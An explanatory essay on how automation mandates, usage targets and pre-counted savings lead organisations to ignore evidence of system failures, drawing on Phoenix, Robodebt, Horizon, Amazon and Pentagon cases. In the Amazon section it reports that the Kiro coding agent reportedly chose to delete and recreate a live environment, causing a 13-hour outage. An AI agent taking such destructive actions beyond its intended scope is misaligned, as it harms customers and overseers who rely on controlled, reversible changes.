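# How Mandates to Automate Override Evidence That a System Is Unreliable

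## What an automation mandate is and how evidence of failure should reach it

An automation mandate is an instruction from the top of an organisation to use an automated system, backed by targets, deadlines, budgets or staff cuts. Governments have mandated automated systems to pay their employees, collect debts and detect benefit fraud, and companies now mandate the use of AI assistants. Some of these systems perform critical functions, which are tasks where a wrong decision can make someone lose their income, liberty, health or life.

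In several cases an organisation or its supplier had good evidence that a system was making errors, and the organisation went on using it, sometimes for years. Five of these cases have left an unusually full public record, because inquiries, auditors or journalists went through the files:

- Phoenix is the payroll system that Canada's government chose to replace a 40-year-old one serving 290,000 employees, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018); its executives cancelled a pilot that would have assessed its readiness, the Auditor General found, and it then failed to pay tens of thousands of people correctly on time.
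- MiDAS is the software with which Michigan's unemployment agency made fraud findings against claimants for close to two years without active human oversight, although records on which Government Technology reported show that officials should have known of a data fault more than a year before they ended that practice.
- Horizon is the accounting software of British Post Office branches, and some employees of its supplier, Fujitsu, knew before roll-out that it could show losses that did not exist, as the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found; the Post Office went on to prosecute people who ran branches over shortfalls in its figures.
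- In the Dutch childcare benefits affair the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019, as DutchNews reported in *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), while the National Ombudsman had been publishing warnings since 2010.
- Robodebt was an Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts by treating a year's earnings as if they had come in evenly, and the government kept it until November 2019 despite heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview on the website of Australia's financial regulator.

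None of the five involves generative AI. Phoenix and Horizon are ordinary business software, and Robodebt applied a fixed formula. The Dutch affair is a borderline case. The Dutch House of Representatives' committee report *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) examined discriminatory risk profiles, but according to testimony in NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023), people had deliberately made the decisions. The organisational side of these cases (who sees an error, whom they can tell, and who can act on it) carries over to AI better than the technical side. A fixed formula makes the same mistake for everyone in the same position, so one proven error can discredit a whole class of outputs. A learned model's errors are usually more scattered, so one wrong answer is weak evidence about the next. An organisation that uses such a model has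 to check a sample of its outputs before it knows much about the model's reliability.

The cases are also a skewed sample. Mandates that work don't lead to royal commissions, and faulty systems that their owners quietly drop rarely make the news. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched a public repository of 2,109 entries on AI incidents and controversies and found 91 systems that organisations had abandoned, 85% of them after deployment. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of the 91. They then surveyed 28 practitioners and heard about 12 abandoned projects. Many of these had ended before deployment, and the usual reasons were technical problems, cost or internal priorities. The survey is tiny, but it suggests that the public record misses most cases in which an organisation reconsidered a system and dropped it. The famous cases can therefore show how an organisation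 comes to disregard evidence, but not how often this happens.

### A decision that does not wait for results

Much workplace AI use began without a mandate. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public-sector workers in four regions, found that individual use was ahead of organisational adoption in all four. The widest gap was in education in the EU, where 86% of respondents used AI but only 22% reported that their organisation had adopted it. Organisational adoption need not involve a mandate either, since an employer can supply a tool without requiring anyone to use it. Voluntary use provides a check on reliability, because a teacher who keeps getting bad answers from a tool can stop using it.

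Under an automation mandate, leaders decide to use a system before they know whether it works, or regardless of whether it does. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear example at a large Chinese medical-device company. The company opened an internal AI assistant to its non-production staff on 1 March 2025. After a month, only 14.8% of them had submitted any queries. The chief executive's office then ordered all of them, about 5,000 people, to submit at least 200 queries a month. The penalty was a formal warning for a first failure and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for repeated failure.

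Low use could have meant that the assistant was not much help, or only that people were busy and set in their ways. The order was a response to the low use itself, whatever the reason for it. Three months later branches complained that 200 queries took too much time, and headquarters halved the target, again without reviewing usage or the content of the queries. This doesn't make the order foolish, since another 31.2% of employees tried the assistant for the first time in the following month, and some of them may have found it useful. But employees could no longer choose to leave the tool alone, so the company lost one of its easiest ways to learn whether the tool was worth using.

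Mandates can also be softer. The designers interviewed for *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (2026) said that management largely drove formal adoption, that companies invested in tools with unclear productivity gains, and that practitioners had little say. One respondent to Chappidi and Singh's survey warned a client that a system for extracting details from leases might hallucinate (produce fluent but false statements), but the client wanted an AI solution first, and the project went ahead. It was one of five systems in the survey that went ahead even though respondents thought the organisation should have dropped them. Most respondents knew of no formal process for deciding whether to drop a system.

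An organisation can mandate a system without writing a memo. An agency that dismisses the people who did the work by hand has mandated the system, whatever its policy calls the tool. A practical way to recognise a mandate is to ask what result would lead the organisation to give up the system. If nobody can name one, the system is mandated, and there is no agreed point at which evidence of failure would end its use.

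### What counts as an error

Reliability evidence is any information on how often a system is wrong and in which cases, whether it comes from tests, audits, complaints or court rulings. The error rate is the share of a system's outputs that prove wrong when someone checks them against the facts. This single number can leave out important information. In a made-up example, an agency receives 1,000 benefit claims, of which 50 are fraudulent, and runs them through a system that flags suspected fraud.

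| | System flags the claim | System passes the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The 95 honest claims that the system flags are false positives, and the 10 fraudulent claims that it passes are false negatives. That is 105 errors in 1,000 outputs, or an error rate of 10.5%, so a manager could truthfully report that the system is right about nine times in ten. Yet 95 of the 135 people it flags did nothing wrong, so about 70% of its accusations are false. This happens because fraud is rare here, and even a modest error rate among 950 honest people produces more false flags than the 40 correct ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were fraudulent and the system flagged the same shares of honest and fraudulent claims, about 93% of its flags would be false. In the original example, a system that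 flagged nobody would catch no fraud, but its error rate would be only 5%, about half that of the real system.

Any published error rate needs a stated denominator. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS was wrong in 93% of the fraud findings the state had reviewed by then, not in 93% of all claims. The proportion was lower in a later review of about 28,000 cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that the agency had reversed about 47.5% of the cases it had examined that year.

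The two kinds of error also harm different parties. *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* (Sill, 2026) describes a typical false positive, in which a screening system wrongly marks an application as suspicious and the applicant waits for help while staff review it. A false negative in the same system costs the agency money. In policing, a false negative can instead harm the person who needs protection. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) recounts how Spain's VioGén system, which estimates the risk of further violence from an abuser, underestimated that risk in some cases and left women without protection.

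The 95 honest claimants have good reason to complain, though some will not manage to, while the 10 whose fraud went unnoticed will keep quiet. An agency that relies on complaints can therefore learn something about its false positives but almost nothing about its false negatives. To find those, it has to check a sample of the claims that the system passed.

### The path from an error to a decision

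Evidence can change what an organisation does only if it gets from a single output to someone with power over the whole system. The route has six points, and the evidence can stop at any of them.

1. The system produces an output: a flag, a score, a balance. Someone has to compare outputs with the facts. If nobody does, the organisation has no error rate, and everyone further along is arguing from anecdotes.

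2. A person acts on the output. A caseworker or payroll clerk is often the first who could notice that something is off. That chance disappears when targets reward use of the system, when agreeing with it is safer for one's career than contradicting it, or when the job no longer exists. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts, as Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*.

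3. The output reaches the person it affects, who may know for certain that it is wrong. A claimant knows what she earned. She still has to persuade officials, and perhaps a court, who start from the belief that the computer worked correctly.

4. She complains, or an auditor looks. At this point scattered errors can become a pattern, provided that someone adds them up. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) has a whole part on lawyers, a tribunal, the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, all of whom might have prevented the scheme's continuation "but did not or could not".

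5. The pattern reaches the system's owner, the official or executive who answers for the system as a whole. Warnings get lost on the way up, or arrive in a milder form, or surface somewhere else entirely. In July 2026 a member of Congress said that some staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs were reporting incorrect information from claims-processing tools, according to Robles (2026), in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*. Her remark does not establish how often the tools are wrong. It does show staff concerns coming to light through a legislator.

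6. The owner decides to continue, change or stop. By then the organisation may have spent the money, counted the savings and let the staff go, and the people deciding may be the ones who gave the original order. They can also settle with the most persistent challengers and carry on.

When evidence of failure doesn't get through inside an organisation, it sometimes reaches decision-makers by a longer route, through outside pressure. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, some of them learned models and some hand-written rules. They sorted the events into six phases: discovery of the system or its harms, diagnosis by audits and records requests, dissemination through protest and the press, dialogue with the owner, a decision, and "death", the winding-down and its aftermath. Owners had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems by the time of writing. In many instances, they responded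 to criticism only once it had become widely visible. Because the sample consists of public campaigns, it mostly excludes organisations that listened to their own staff.

### Overriding one case and stopping the system

An override occurs when a person sets aside the system's output in a particular case. A stop ends or suspends use of the system for everyone. In the example above, a careful reviewer might clear 60 of the 95 wrongly flagged claimants. The other 35 would remain under suspicion, and the system would wrongly flag about 95 more people in the next 1,000 claims. Overrides don't change how the system handles later claims unless someone counts them and reports the count to the owner.

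To override a decision, a reviewer needs the facts of that case, enough time to examine them, and permission to disagree. Stopping the whole system requires evidence about its outputs in bulk, authority over the entire operation, and another way to do the work immediately. An organisation can allow overrides freely and still have no way to stop the system. Australian tribunals struck down the use of income averaging in numerous individual Robodebt cases, but the scheme stayed in place, as Community Legal Centres Australia recounts in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

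Repair is an option between these two, in which the owner changes the system and keeps using it. Johnson and colleagues note that Epic rebuilt its widely used model for predicting sepsis, with different inputs and a different target, after outside researchers found flaws in it. Repair is often sensible, but it also lets an owner answer every new piece of evidence with a new version. That is one reason to decide in advance what evidence would be enough to stop using the system.

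Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, divides the power to stop a system into four questions: what can be interrupted, who may do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. A switch addresses only the first. Perez had two language models code incidents from a public database of AI harms and kept the 1,213 in which AI was central. In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In 340 of those, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had put it in place, and 506 of these lacked legal or institutional authority, not technology. Of the 241 stops that did happen, only 32 came from a cut-off built into the system, and companies, agencies, courts and service providers made the rest.

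These figures should be discounted somewhat. A database of harms will under-record systems that someone halted in time. The two models agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60% of incidents before Perez resolved the differences, and a coding rule that treats deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps inflates the figure of 506. The count of actual stops is more reliable, and it suggests that the problem lies more with institutions than with the technical means to stop a system. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems and that organisations suspend their use in some circumstances, but by Perez's reading it does not specify who may order the suspension, on what evidence, or when use may resume.

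Stopping a system does not undo its past decisions. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the home-care hours of disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. One beneficiary wrote to ask the state to turn it off and return to human assessment, which took three years and a court ruling. According to Johnson and colleagues, the state then paid $460,000 to three plaintiffs but nothing to hundreds of others affected by the cuts in the same way. In most of the deployed systems they studied, the owner never reviewed past decisions. British exam boards were an exception. After protests, they withdrew every grade that an algorithm had assigned and issued new ones based on teachers' assessments.

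## Targets that reward using a system rather than its results

When leaders order staff to use a system, the easiest way to check compliance is to measure use. Usage logs record who opened the tool and how often, but not whether its answers were right. Once rewards or penalties depend on those logs, employees have a reason to raise their numbers even when the system doesn't help them, and to keep quiet about its mistakes. The cases in this section all involve AI, mostly tools that run on large language models, so their lessons apply to AI more directly than those of Robodebt or Horizon.

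### How a benefit turns into a count

Organisations usually start with a sensible goal, such as faster software releases or cheaper casework. These results can take months to show, and managers can rarely tell how much the new tool contributed. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo to Amazon's software engineers, Terkowitz (2026) wrote that long-term outcomes are the best measure but arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends. The company had therefore sometimes counted inputs, such as adoption of AI tools or the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes).

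Counting how often people use a system does little harm until a high count brings praise or a low one brings a warning. Gil Luria, a technology analyst interviewed in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026), said, "You get the behavior that you create the incentive for." Economists call this problem Goodhart's Law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

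Errors can also push up counts of use. An engineer who gets a correct answer at the first attempt makes one query, while a colleague who gets four wrong answers and asks again each time makes five and looks like the keener adopter. Counts also combine very different kinds of work. The behavioural-science consultancy BIT (2025) separates shallow adoption, such as drafting emails, from deep adoption, in which people use AI for core tasks and decisions. A target for weekly use counts both equally, though an unreliable tool does far more damage in deep adoption.

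When an employee finds a serious mistake in the tool's output and goes back to doing the work by hand, her usage falls, so her manager receives her complaint together with a low usage score. If his own standing depends on adoption, he can easily conclude that she is resisting change. Sometimes he will be right, which makes it harder to persuade him when he is wrong. Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, argues that when adoption figures shape careers, people share negative findings in private and leaders manage the programme on "filtered evidence". Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, offers this as opinion and has no data on how often it happens. But the incentive to stay quiet is clear, and it does more harm than padded usage numbers because someone can later detect padding in the logs, but there is no record of a complaint that nobody made.

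### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, Secretary of the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), sent senior Pentagon leaders and military commanders an AI strategy memorandum directing them to build an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). The strategy ranges from office chatbots for three million staff to AI agents for planning campaigns and carrying out strikes, so parts of it concern critical functions.

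Hegseth told the department to "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". Its Chief Digital and AI Office is to devise metrics of "AI system usage and mission impact", which are to be the main basis for deciding which capabilities to fund or retire. The office will also rank projects by speed and impact each month. Exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI face a review of their funding. A commander who left AI out of an exercise because she doubted that it worked would therefore have to defend both that decision and the exercise's funding.

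Hegseth ordered leaders to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, operating authorisations, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring "and other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". The closing words are more naturally read as counting testing among the policies that slow things down, though the order could also mean removing whatever holds up testing. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that does not come from statute. That power covers tests that exist only as departmental policy, but not those Congress has written into law. Hegseth did not say that the board would waive any tests.

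In a speech at SpaceX, he said that barriers in these areas were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. An official's request for another month of testing could easily count as one of those risks.

In the strategy's best-known sentence, Hegseth tells leaders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means that a system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. Hegseth did not define the word, and in a memorandum about bureaucratic obstacles it might also mean agreement between offices. If he meant it in the AI sense, he decided in advance for the whole department a trade-off that ought to depend on the system. Misalignment that is only a nuisance in an assistant for travel claims could kill people in an agent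 used to plan strikes.

The department has real reasons for haste. It believes it is in a race with adversaries, and delay can do harm that doesn't appear in test reports, since troops go on using whatever the new tool would have replaced. Models also change so quickly that a year-long evaluation may describe a model its developer has already replaced. The strategy calls for the latest models within 30 days of public release, and for experiments that put tools in operators' hands and gather feedback "within days not years". Such field experiments produce evidence about reliability, often better evidence than a laboratory can. The measures also include mission impact, which is a result, as well as usage, and the plan allows for retiring tools that do badly.

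This argument holds only if reports of failures from the field can stop a tool from being used. Usage figures are available on the first day, but the impact of a system for planning campaigns may stay unclear until there is a campaign. Until then, decisions are likely to depend more on the usage figures. Operators will also be reporting failures to leaders who must show progress on adoption every month. Hegseth gave one board the power to remove obstacles but did not make any equivalent body responsible for stopping a tool.

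### Amazon, Kiro and the 80% target

In July 2025 Amazon launched Kiro, a coding agent (an AI tool that can make changes itself as well as suggest them). Leaders then set a goal of 80% weekly use among its engineers and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, which draws on reporting by the Financial Times. Amazon also sells Kiro to customers, which gave it a commercial reason to want its own developers to use it.

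In mid-December 2025 a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, went down for 13 hours. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. The company told reporters that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

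The Financial Times reported a second disruption involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that the disruption had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

These accounts of the December interruption conflict less than they seem to. The newspaper's sources described what the tool did, and Amazon explained why the tool was able to do it. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have caused the same damage. But overly broad permissions matter more when an agent is using them, and a target of 80% weekly use makes that happen much more often. Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems.

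More serious failures followed on the retail side in early March 2026, when Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage that locked customers out of checkout (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Amazon reportedly lost 120,000 orders in another outage on 2 March (The Safety Mag, *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*).

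Staff prepared a briefing note for a meeting about the outages. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note described a "trend of incidents" whose features included "Gen-AI assisted changes". Its list of contributing factors included new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". The Financial Times compared two versions of the note and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

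Amazon disputed most of this. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, that none involved AI-written code, and that the newspaper had corrected some of its initial claims. In that one incident, Amazon said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company also denied reports that engineers would need new approvals for AI-assisted work. The Safety Mag describes 90 days of stricter reviews for changes to critical systems, which is consistent with the denial if the reviews applied to all such changes, with or without AI.

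Amazon's rebuttal does not mention the deletion. The editor may have removed the claim because closer analysis did not support it, which would fit the company's account, or because it was true and embarrassing. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and it doesn't show that the 80% target caused any of the outages.

Amazon's statement that the cause of the wiki incident was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud, objected that an AI tool had still given an engineer bad advice, which broke the site. That advice is relevant to the tool's reliability whether or not it took the form of code. A count of weekly users would simply have included the engineer as another developer using AI.

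#### From the leaderboard to the October memo

By the spring, some Amazon employees were setting AI agents to pointless tasks to climb Kirorank, an internal leaderboard that ranked staff by their AI activity. The practice was known as tokenmaxxing. Amazon told staff that their token counts would not affect performance reviews, but Roytburg reported that several employees told the Financial Times they thought managers were watching, and that one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. A Meta employee had built a similar leaderboard there.

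Amazon closed Kirorank in May 2026, according to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." The Miami Herald reported a spokesperson's statement that a group of employees had created the board as an informal tracker and that it was never meant to promote use for its own sake. If that is accurate, the episode shows that even an informal ranking can be gamed. Kirorank carried no official penalty, but staff gamed it because they believed somebody important might be looking at it.

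According to Heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, the company now uses a measure it calls "normalised deployments", which tracks how regularly developers use AI to write meaningful code. This is harder to inflate with idle agents, but it is still a measure of use and, as reported, does not track whether the code later fails.

In the memo Amazon published on 27 October 2026, Terkowitz calls the company's input metrics "deeply flawed" and warns that they could do harm if used as targets. He also tells engineers that if their work does not benefit from current AI tools, "that is a finding, not a failing", and that they should document the reasons and take them to their managers. Few companies have told their own staff this so clearly, and it addresses the problem that an employee's complaint can look like resistance.

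The rest of the memo, however, supports using the metrics. Terkowitz writes that the flawed metrics correlate well with the outputs that matter, and that people who aren't adopting AI or raising their output are falling behind. He advises managers to find out why the lowest tenth of users are not using AI effectively, and to check that the heaviest tenth have results that match their usage. He thinks it is appropriate for engineers to consider the metrics, with care, when thinking about their careers. He does not say whether the metrics count in formal reviews or promotions, as Tilo (2026) points out in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*. An engineer with a negative finding will probably be in the lowest tenth, and her manager decides whether to treat it as a finding.

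The correlation may well be real, and checking heavy users' results is a good idea. But the correlation is with productivity and delivery, and a team can deliver more code while causing more outages. It also comes from a company that says it does not penalise low use, and it may not hold where the pressure to use the system is stronger.

### Two hundred queries a month

The Chinese medical-device company that ordered about 5,000 staff to submit 200 queries a month used warnings and fines to apply that stronger pressure. *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026), a teaching case from the University of Hong Kong, describes what the usage logs showed.

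The assistant was useful. It combined a language model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with the company's technical documents and customer records, and it could produce market research in minutes instead of days. But employees' use of it depended more on the quota than on its merits. Although employees were warned only if they made fewer than 180 queries, a large share recorded exactly 200. Use stayed low for most of each month and then rose sharply in the last few days. Some people asked the same question repeatedly.

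If everyone complied, the quota would generate a million queries a month, which would look impressive in a board presentation. But that total would be almost useless for judging whether the assistant's answers were correct, since many of the people asking had no interest in the answers.

When the company halved the quota in July 2025, the cluster promptly moved from 200 queries to 100. The rush at the end of the month eased, the share of repeated questions fell, and the questions had more to do with people's work. The lower target produced fewer but better queries, though a manager who tracked only the total would have seen a decline.

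Gong and colleagues also compared usage with sales results for some of the sales staff. Those who made more queries in total tended to sell less, but those who made more work-related queries tended to sell more. The researchers' explanation is that padding used up selling time while real use helped. The comparison can't prove this, because weaker salespeople may have had more time for padding, and stronger ones may ask better questions. Even so, whether the logs suggested that the assistant helped or hurt sales depended on whether anyone had read the queries.

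### When compulsion corrects a mistake

Mandates are easier to defend than these cases suggest, because people also reject tools that work. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to distrust algorithms that perform as well as people or better. National Law Review's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* (2025) describes a review of many studies in which people often preferred human decisions to more accurate AI. The aversion wasn't universal, since people readily turned to AI for tasks such as forecasting stock prices. Where it exists, low use is poor evidence against a tool, and leaving the choice to staff can let them go on rejecting one that works.

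In 2019, sales staff at a Chinese online education company booked trial classes for prospective pupils and could either choose the teacher themselves or let an algorithm choose. They used the algorithm for only about a fifth of bookings, mainly for leads who seemed unlikely to buy. Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*, by one of the researchers who studied the company, describes a vicious cycle in which staff gave the tool their worst leads, its results looked poor, and this confirmed their distrust.

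A made-up example shows how giving an algorithm mostly weak leads can make it look worse than it is. Suppose strong leads buy 30% of the time and weak ones 10%, whether the algorithm or a salesperson picks the teacher. A salesperson has 50 of each. She gives the algorithm 16 weak leads and 4 strong ones and handles the other 80 herself. On average, 14% of the algorithm's leads and 21.5% of hers will buy. She will conclude that the algorithm is about a third worse than she is, even though the two are equally good.

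The company broke the cycle with a field experiment, described in *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*. For three weeks, 59 of the 171 sales workers had to use the algorithm for every booking, 53 had to book by hand, and the other 59 could choose as before. Over the following month, when everyone could choose again, the first group's use of the algorithm was an estimated 15.8 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, based on a comparison with the group that could always choose. Workers in the first group also began to trust the algorithm with better leads.

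Habit might explain some of this, but the researchers found more support for learning. Workers whose sales rates improved most during the compulsory period later used the algorithm most. Cao, Hu and colleagues report in *Appendices for “How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption”* that, before the experiment, how much a worker used the algorithm was not detectably related to how well it had recently performed for that worker. So voluntary use, which can provide a check on a system, was not doing so here, because workers had a choice but were not learning from the results.

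During the three weeks, the difference in sales rates between the compulsory group and the free group was small and statistically insignificant, so the study does not show that the algorithm sold more classes. CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?* describes the tool as selling about as well as people do while saving them considerable effort. About 18% of the participants left the company during the experiment, but at similar rates in every group, so departures probably don't explain the result.

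The education company and the medical-device company both forced staff to use a tool that had some value. One corrected a false belief, and the other got repeated questions at the end of the month. Several differences in design probably explain the different outcomes, but comparing two companies with different tools isn't enough to tell which mattered most.

The education company required workers to use the tool for bookings with actual pupils, so nobody could pad the figures, whereas the medical-device company accepted more or less any query. The education company also had a measure of success that did not depend on use, which was whether the pupil bought a course within 17 days, and it had other groups to compare with. If the algorithm had been much worse than the staff, sales would have fallen in the first group and not in the others. "Our initial goal was simply to obtain a fair performance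 evaluation," Cao told CUHK Business School, and the lasting rise in use came as a surprise. The requirement ended after three weeks, so workers could then act on what they had learned, and their choices became informative again. The medical-device company's quota had no end date.

A short compulsory trial with a control group takes away the employee's choice for a while, as a usage target does, but it produces evidence about whether the system is reliable. A usage target produces compliance, which is then counted as adoption.

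The lesson is harder to apply in critical functions. Sales workers find out within weeks whether a pupil has bought a course, but a benefits officer who has to follow a fraud flag may never learn whether the claimant was honest. Three weeks of mandatory use might teach her only that the tool is quick. Errors during the trial can also do more harm, since a false accusation can deprive a family of its income, while a badly matched teacher loses the company a sale. An agency that suspects its staff distrust the tool unfairly could first run the tool on closed cases whose facts it has already established, and show staff the results.

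## Savings counted and staff cut before the system works

Usage targets discourage employees from reporting that a system doesn't work, and savings targets make it hard for their managers to act on such reports. Someone proposing a new system estimates that it will replace several hundred people. The finance ministry uses that estimate to lower the department's budget for the years after the launch. The department can stay within the lower budget only by cutting posts, and because relocations and redundancies take time, it often starts before the system is finished. Before the cuts, a bad test result would have been a reason to revise the estimate. Afterwards, acting on the same result means asking for money that the ministry has already allocated elsewhere and trying to rehire staff who have retired or found other jobs.

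Budgeting this way leaves no money for the possibility that the system fails. There is still a decent case for it, because a department that gets new software and keeps all its old staff saves nothing, and a ministry that waits for proof may wait forever. Robodebt, too, entered the Australian budget as a saving. The lack of a fallback is a separate problem from sunk costs, since even a manager who ignores past spending can't return to a way of working that no longer exists.

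### How Phoenix was supposed to save C$70 million a year

IBM built Phoenix, Canada's federal payroll system, by adapting commercial software. The budget trap, in which savings are counted and staff are cut before the system works, would have been the same if Phoenix had used AI.

The government had good reason to replace its old pay system. The system was failing and pay offices were losing staff, according to *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), a briefing from Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department that ran the project. In 2009 the department proposed to buy new software and move the pay work of 46 departments and agencies to one centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The government expected to save about C$70 million a year from 2016–17.

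The Auditor General of Canada traced most of that sum to an assumption about pay advisers, the specialists who process pay and correct errors. Each adviser had been handling an average of 184 employees' files. The department expected this to rise to 200 after the move to Miramichi and to at least 400 once Phoenix was running, so it planned to replace about 1,200 posts with 550, including 460 for advisers. The 46 organisations had 184,000 employees, or 400 for each of the 460 advisers, so the plan depended on advisers reaching that average.

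By July 2015 the department knew that the Miramichi advisers could manage only about 150 files each. Many experienced advisers had not moved there, and their replacements were still learning the job. The centre could handle about 69,000 files and already had 92,000, with another 92,000 due to arrive with Phoenix. At 150 files per adviser, 184,000 files would need about 1,230 advisers, roughly the number of posts the plan abolished. The executives did not hire more advisers or revise the savings. Unprocessed pay requests were already piling up before Phoenix had paid anyone, so the reorganisation was causing harm regardless of any faults in the software.

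### Fitting the software to its budget

The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that controls spending, had approved C$155 million to build Phoenix. In spring 2012 IBM put the cost at C$274 million. The Auditor General of Canada found that the department did not consider asking for more money. Instead, the three executives responsible for Phoenix worked with IBM to shrink the project.

They removed or postponed more than 100 important functions, including retroactive pay and the automatic calculation of raises for people standing in for a superior. They dropped some tests, assigned fewer people to the work and cut the gap between the two waves of the launch from seven months to two. They did not check whether this smaller system could still save C$70 million a year.

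The department had planned to pilot Phoenix in one department while the old system went on paying that department's staff. In June 2015 the executives cancelled the pilot because Phoenix had major defects and was unstable, and they couldn't reschedule it without delaying the launch. The cancellation was itself strong evidence that Phoenix was unreliable, since a system too faulty to pilot is too faulty to launch, but the executives treated it as a scheduling problem.

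Auditors later checked 111 of the 984 functions due at launch and found that 30 were missing. Of the other 81, 20% had failed their tests. The department did not retest those functions, and nobody tested the system as a whole.

In January 2016, 14 departments and agencies raised significant concerns with the Phoenix project, including incomplete and failed tests. Gartner, a consultancy working for the Treasury Board's staff, reported on 11 February that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simpler pay, and running the old system in parallel. The executives did not consider these findings before the launch. The department had also hired S.i. Systems to review readiness. The firm concluded that Phoenix was ready, but the executives had helped write the interview questions and had approved a list of interviewees made up entirely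 of project staff.

On 18 February the executives told the department's most senior official that everything was ready. Their briefing documents left out the serious problems they knew about, though the Auditor General of Canada doubted that they fully understood how bad those problems were.

At a meeting of more than 30 senior officials from across the government on 29 January, the department's representatives had listed the risks of *not* launching Phoenix. They lacked the money and pay advisers to keep the old system going, they would have to ask the Treasury Board for more funds, and the next chance to launch might be a long way off. None of these risks depended on whether Phoenix worked. But the shortage was probably real, and the savings plan had helped to create it. Running both systems, as Gartner advised, would have required the people whose posts the plan had removed.

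The contingency plan, finished less than two weeks before the launch, had the same gap. In all but one of its scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while staff fixed any problems.

### The launch, the bill and the replacement

Phoenix went live in 34 departments and agencies on 24 February 2016 and in the other 67 on 21 April. According to the Auditor General of Canada, about 30% of employees had errors in their 6 April 2016 pay, and a year later 51% did. By June 2017, more than 494,500 pay requests were outstanding, and errors had left more than C$520 million in pay owed to or by employees.

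In June 2025 a senior official put the cost of fixing the problems at C$5.1 billion (Duggan, 2025, *Fixing Phoenix payroll problems cost Ottawa $5.1-billion, says federal official*). That is more than 70 years of the promised savings. The Government of Canada's *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2024–25* lists C$937.5 million for that fiscal year alone, although this includes some regular pay work that any system would need.

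Phoenix now works much better than it did. Public Services and Procurement Canada reports that pay accuracy averaged 98.4% at the end of 2025, and it attributes most of the remaining errors to personnel changes that departments enter late or incorrectly. On 25 March 2026, the pay centre had 206,000 transactions waiting. About 74,000 were within normal processing times, but 92,000 were more than a year old. The department had aimed to have none that old by the end of March.

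The government has chosen Dayforce to replace Phoenix. Testing with real employee data began in June 2026, and the first three organisations are due to move in 2027, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*. This time the department plans to run both systems side by side and compare the results before the full launch, and says it will start each phase only when the organisations involved are ready.

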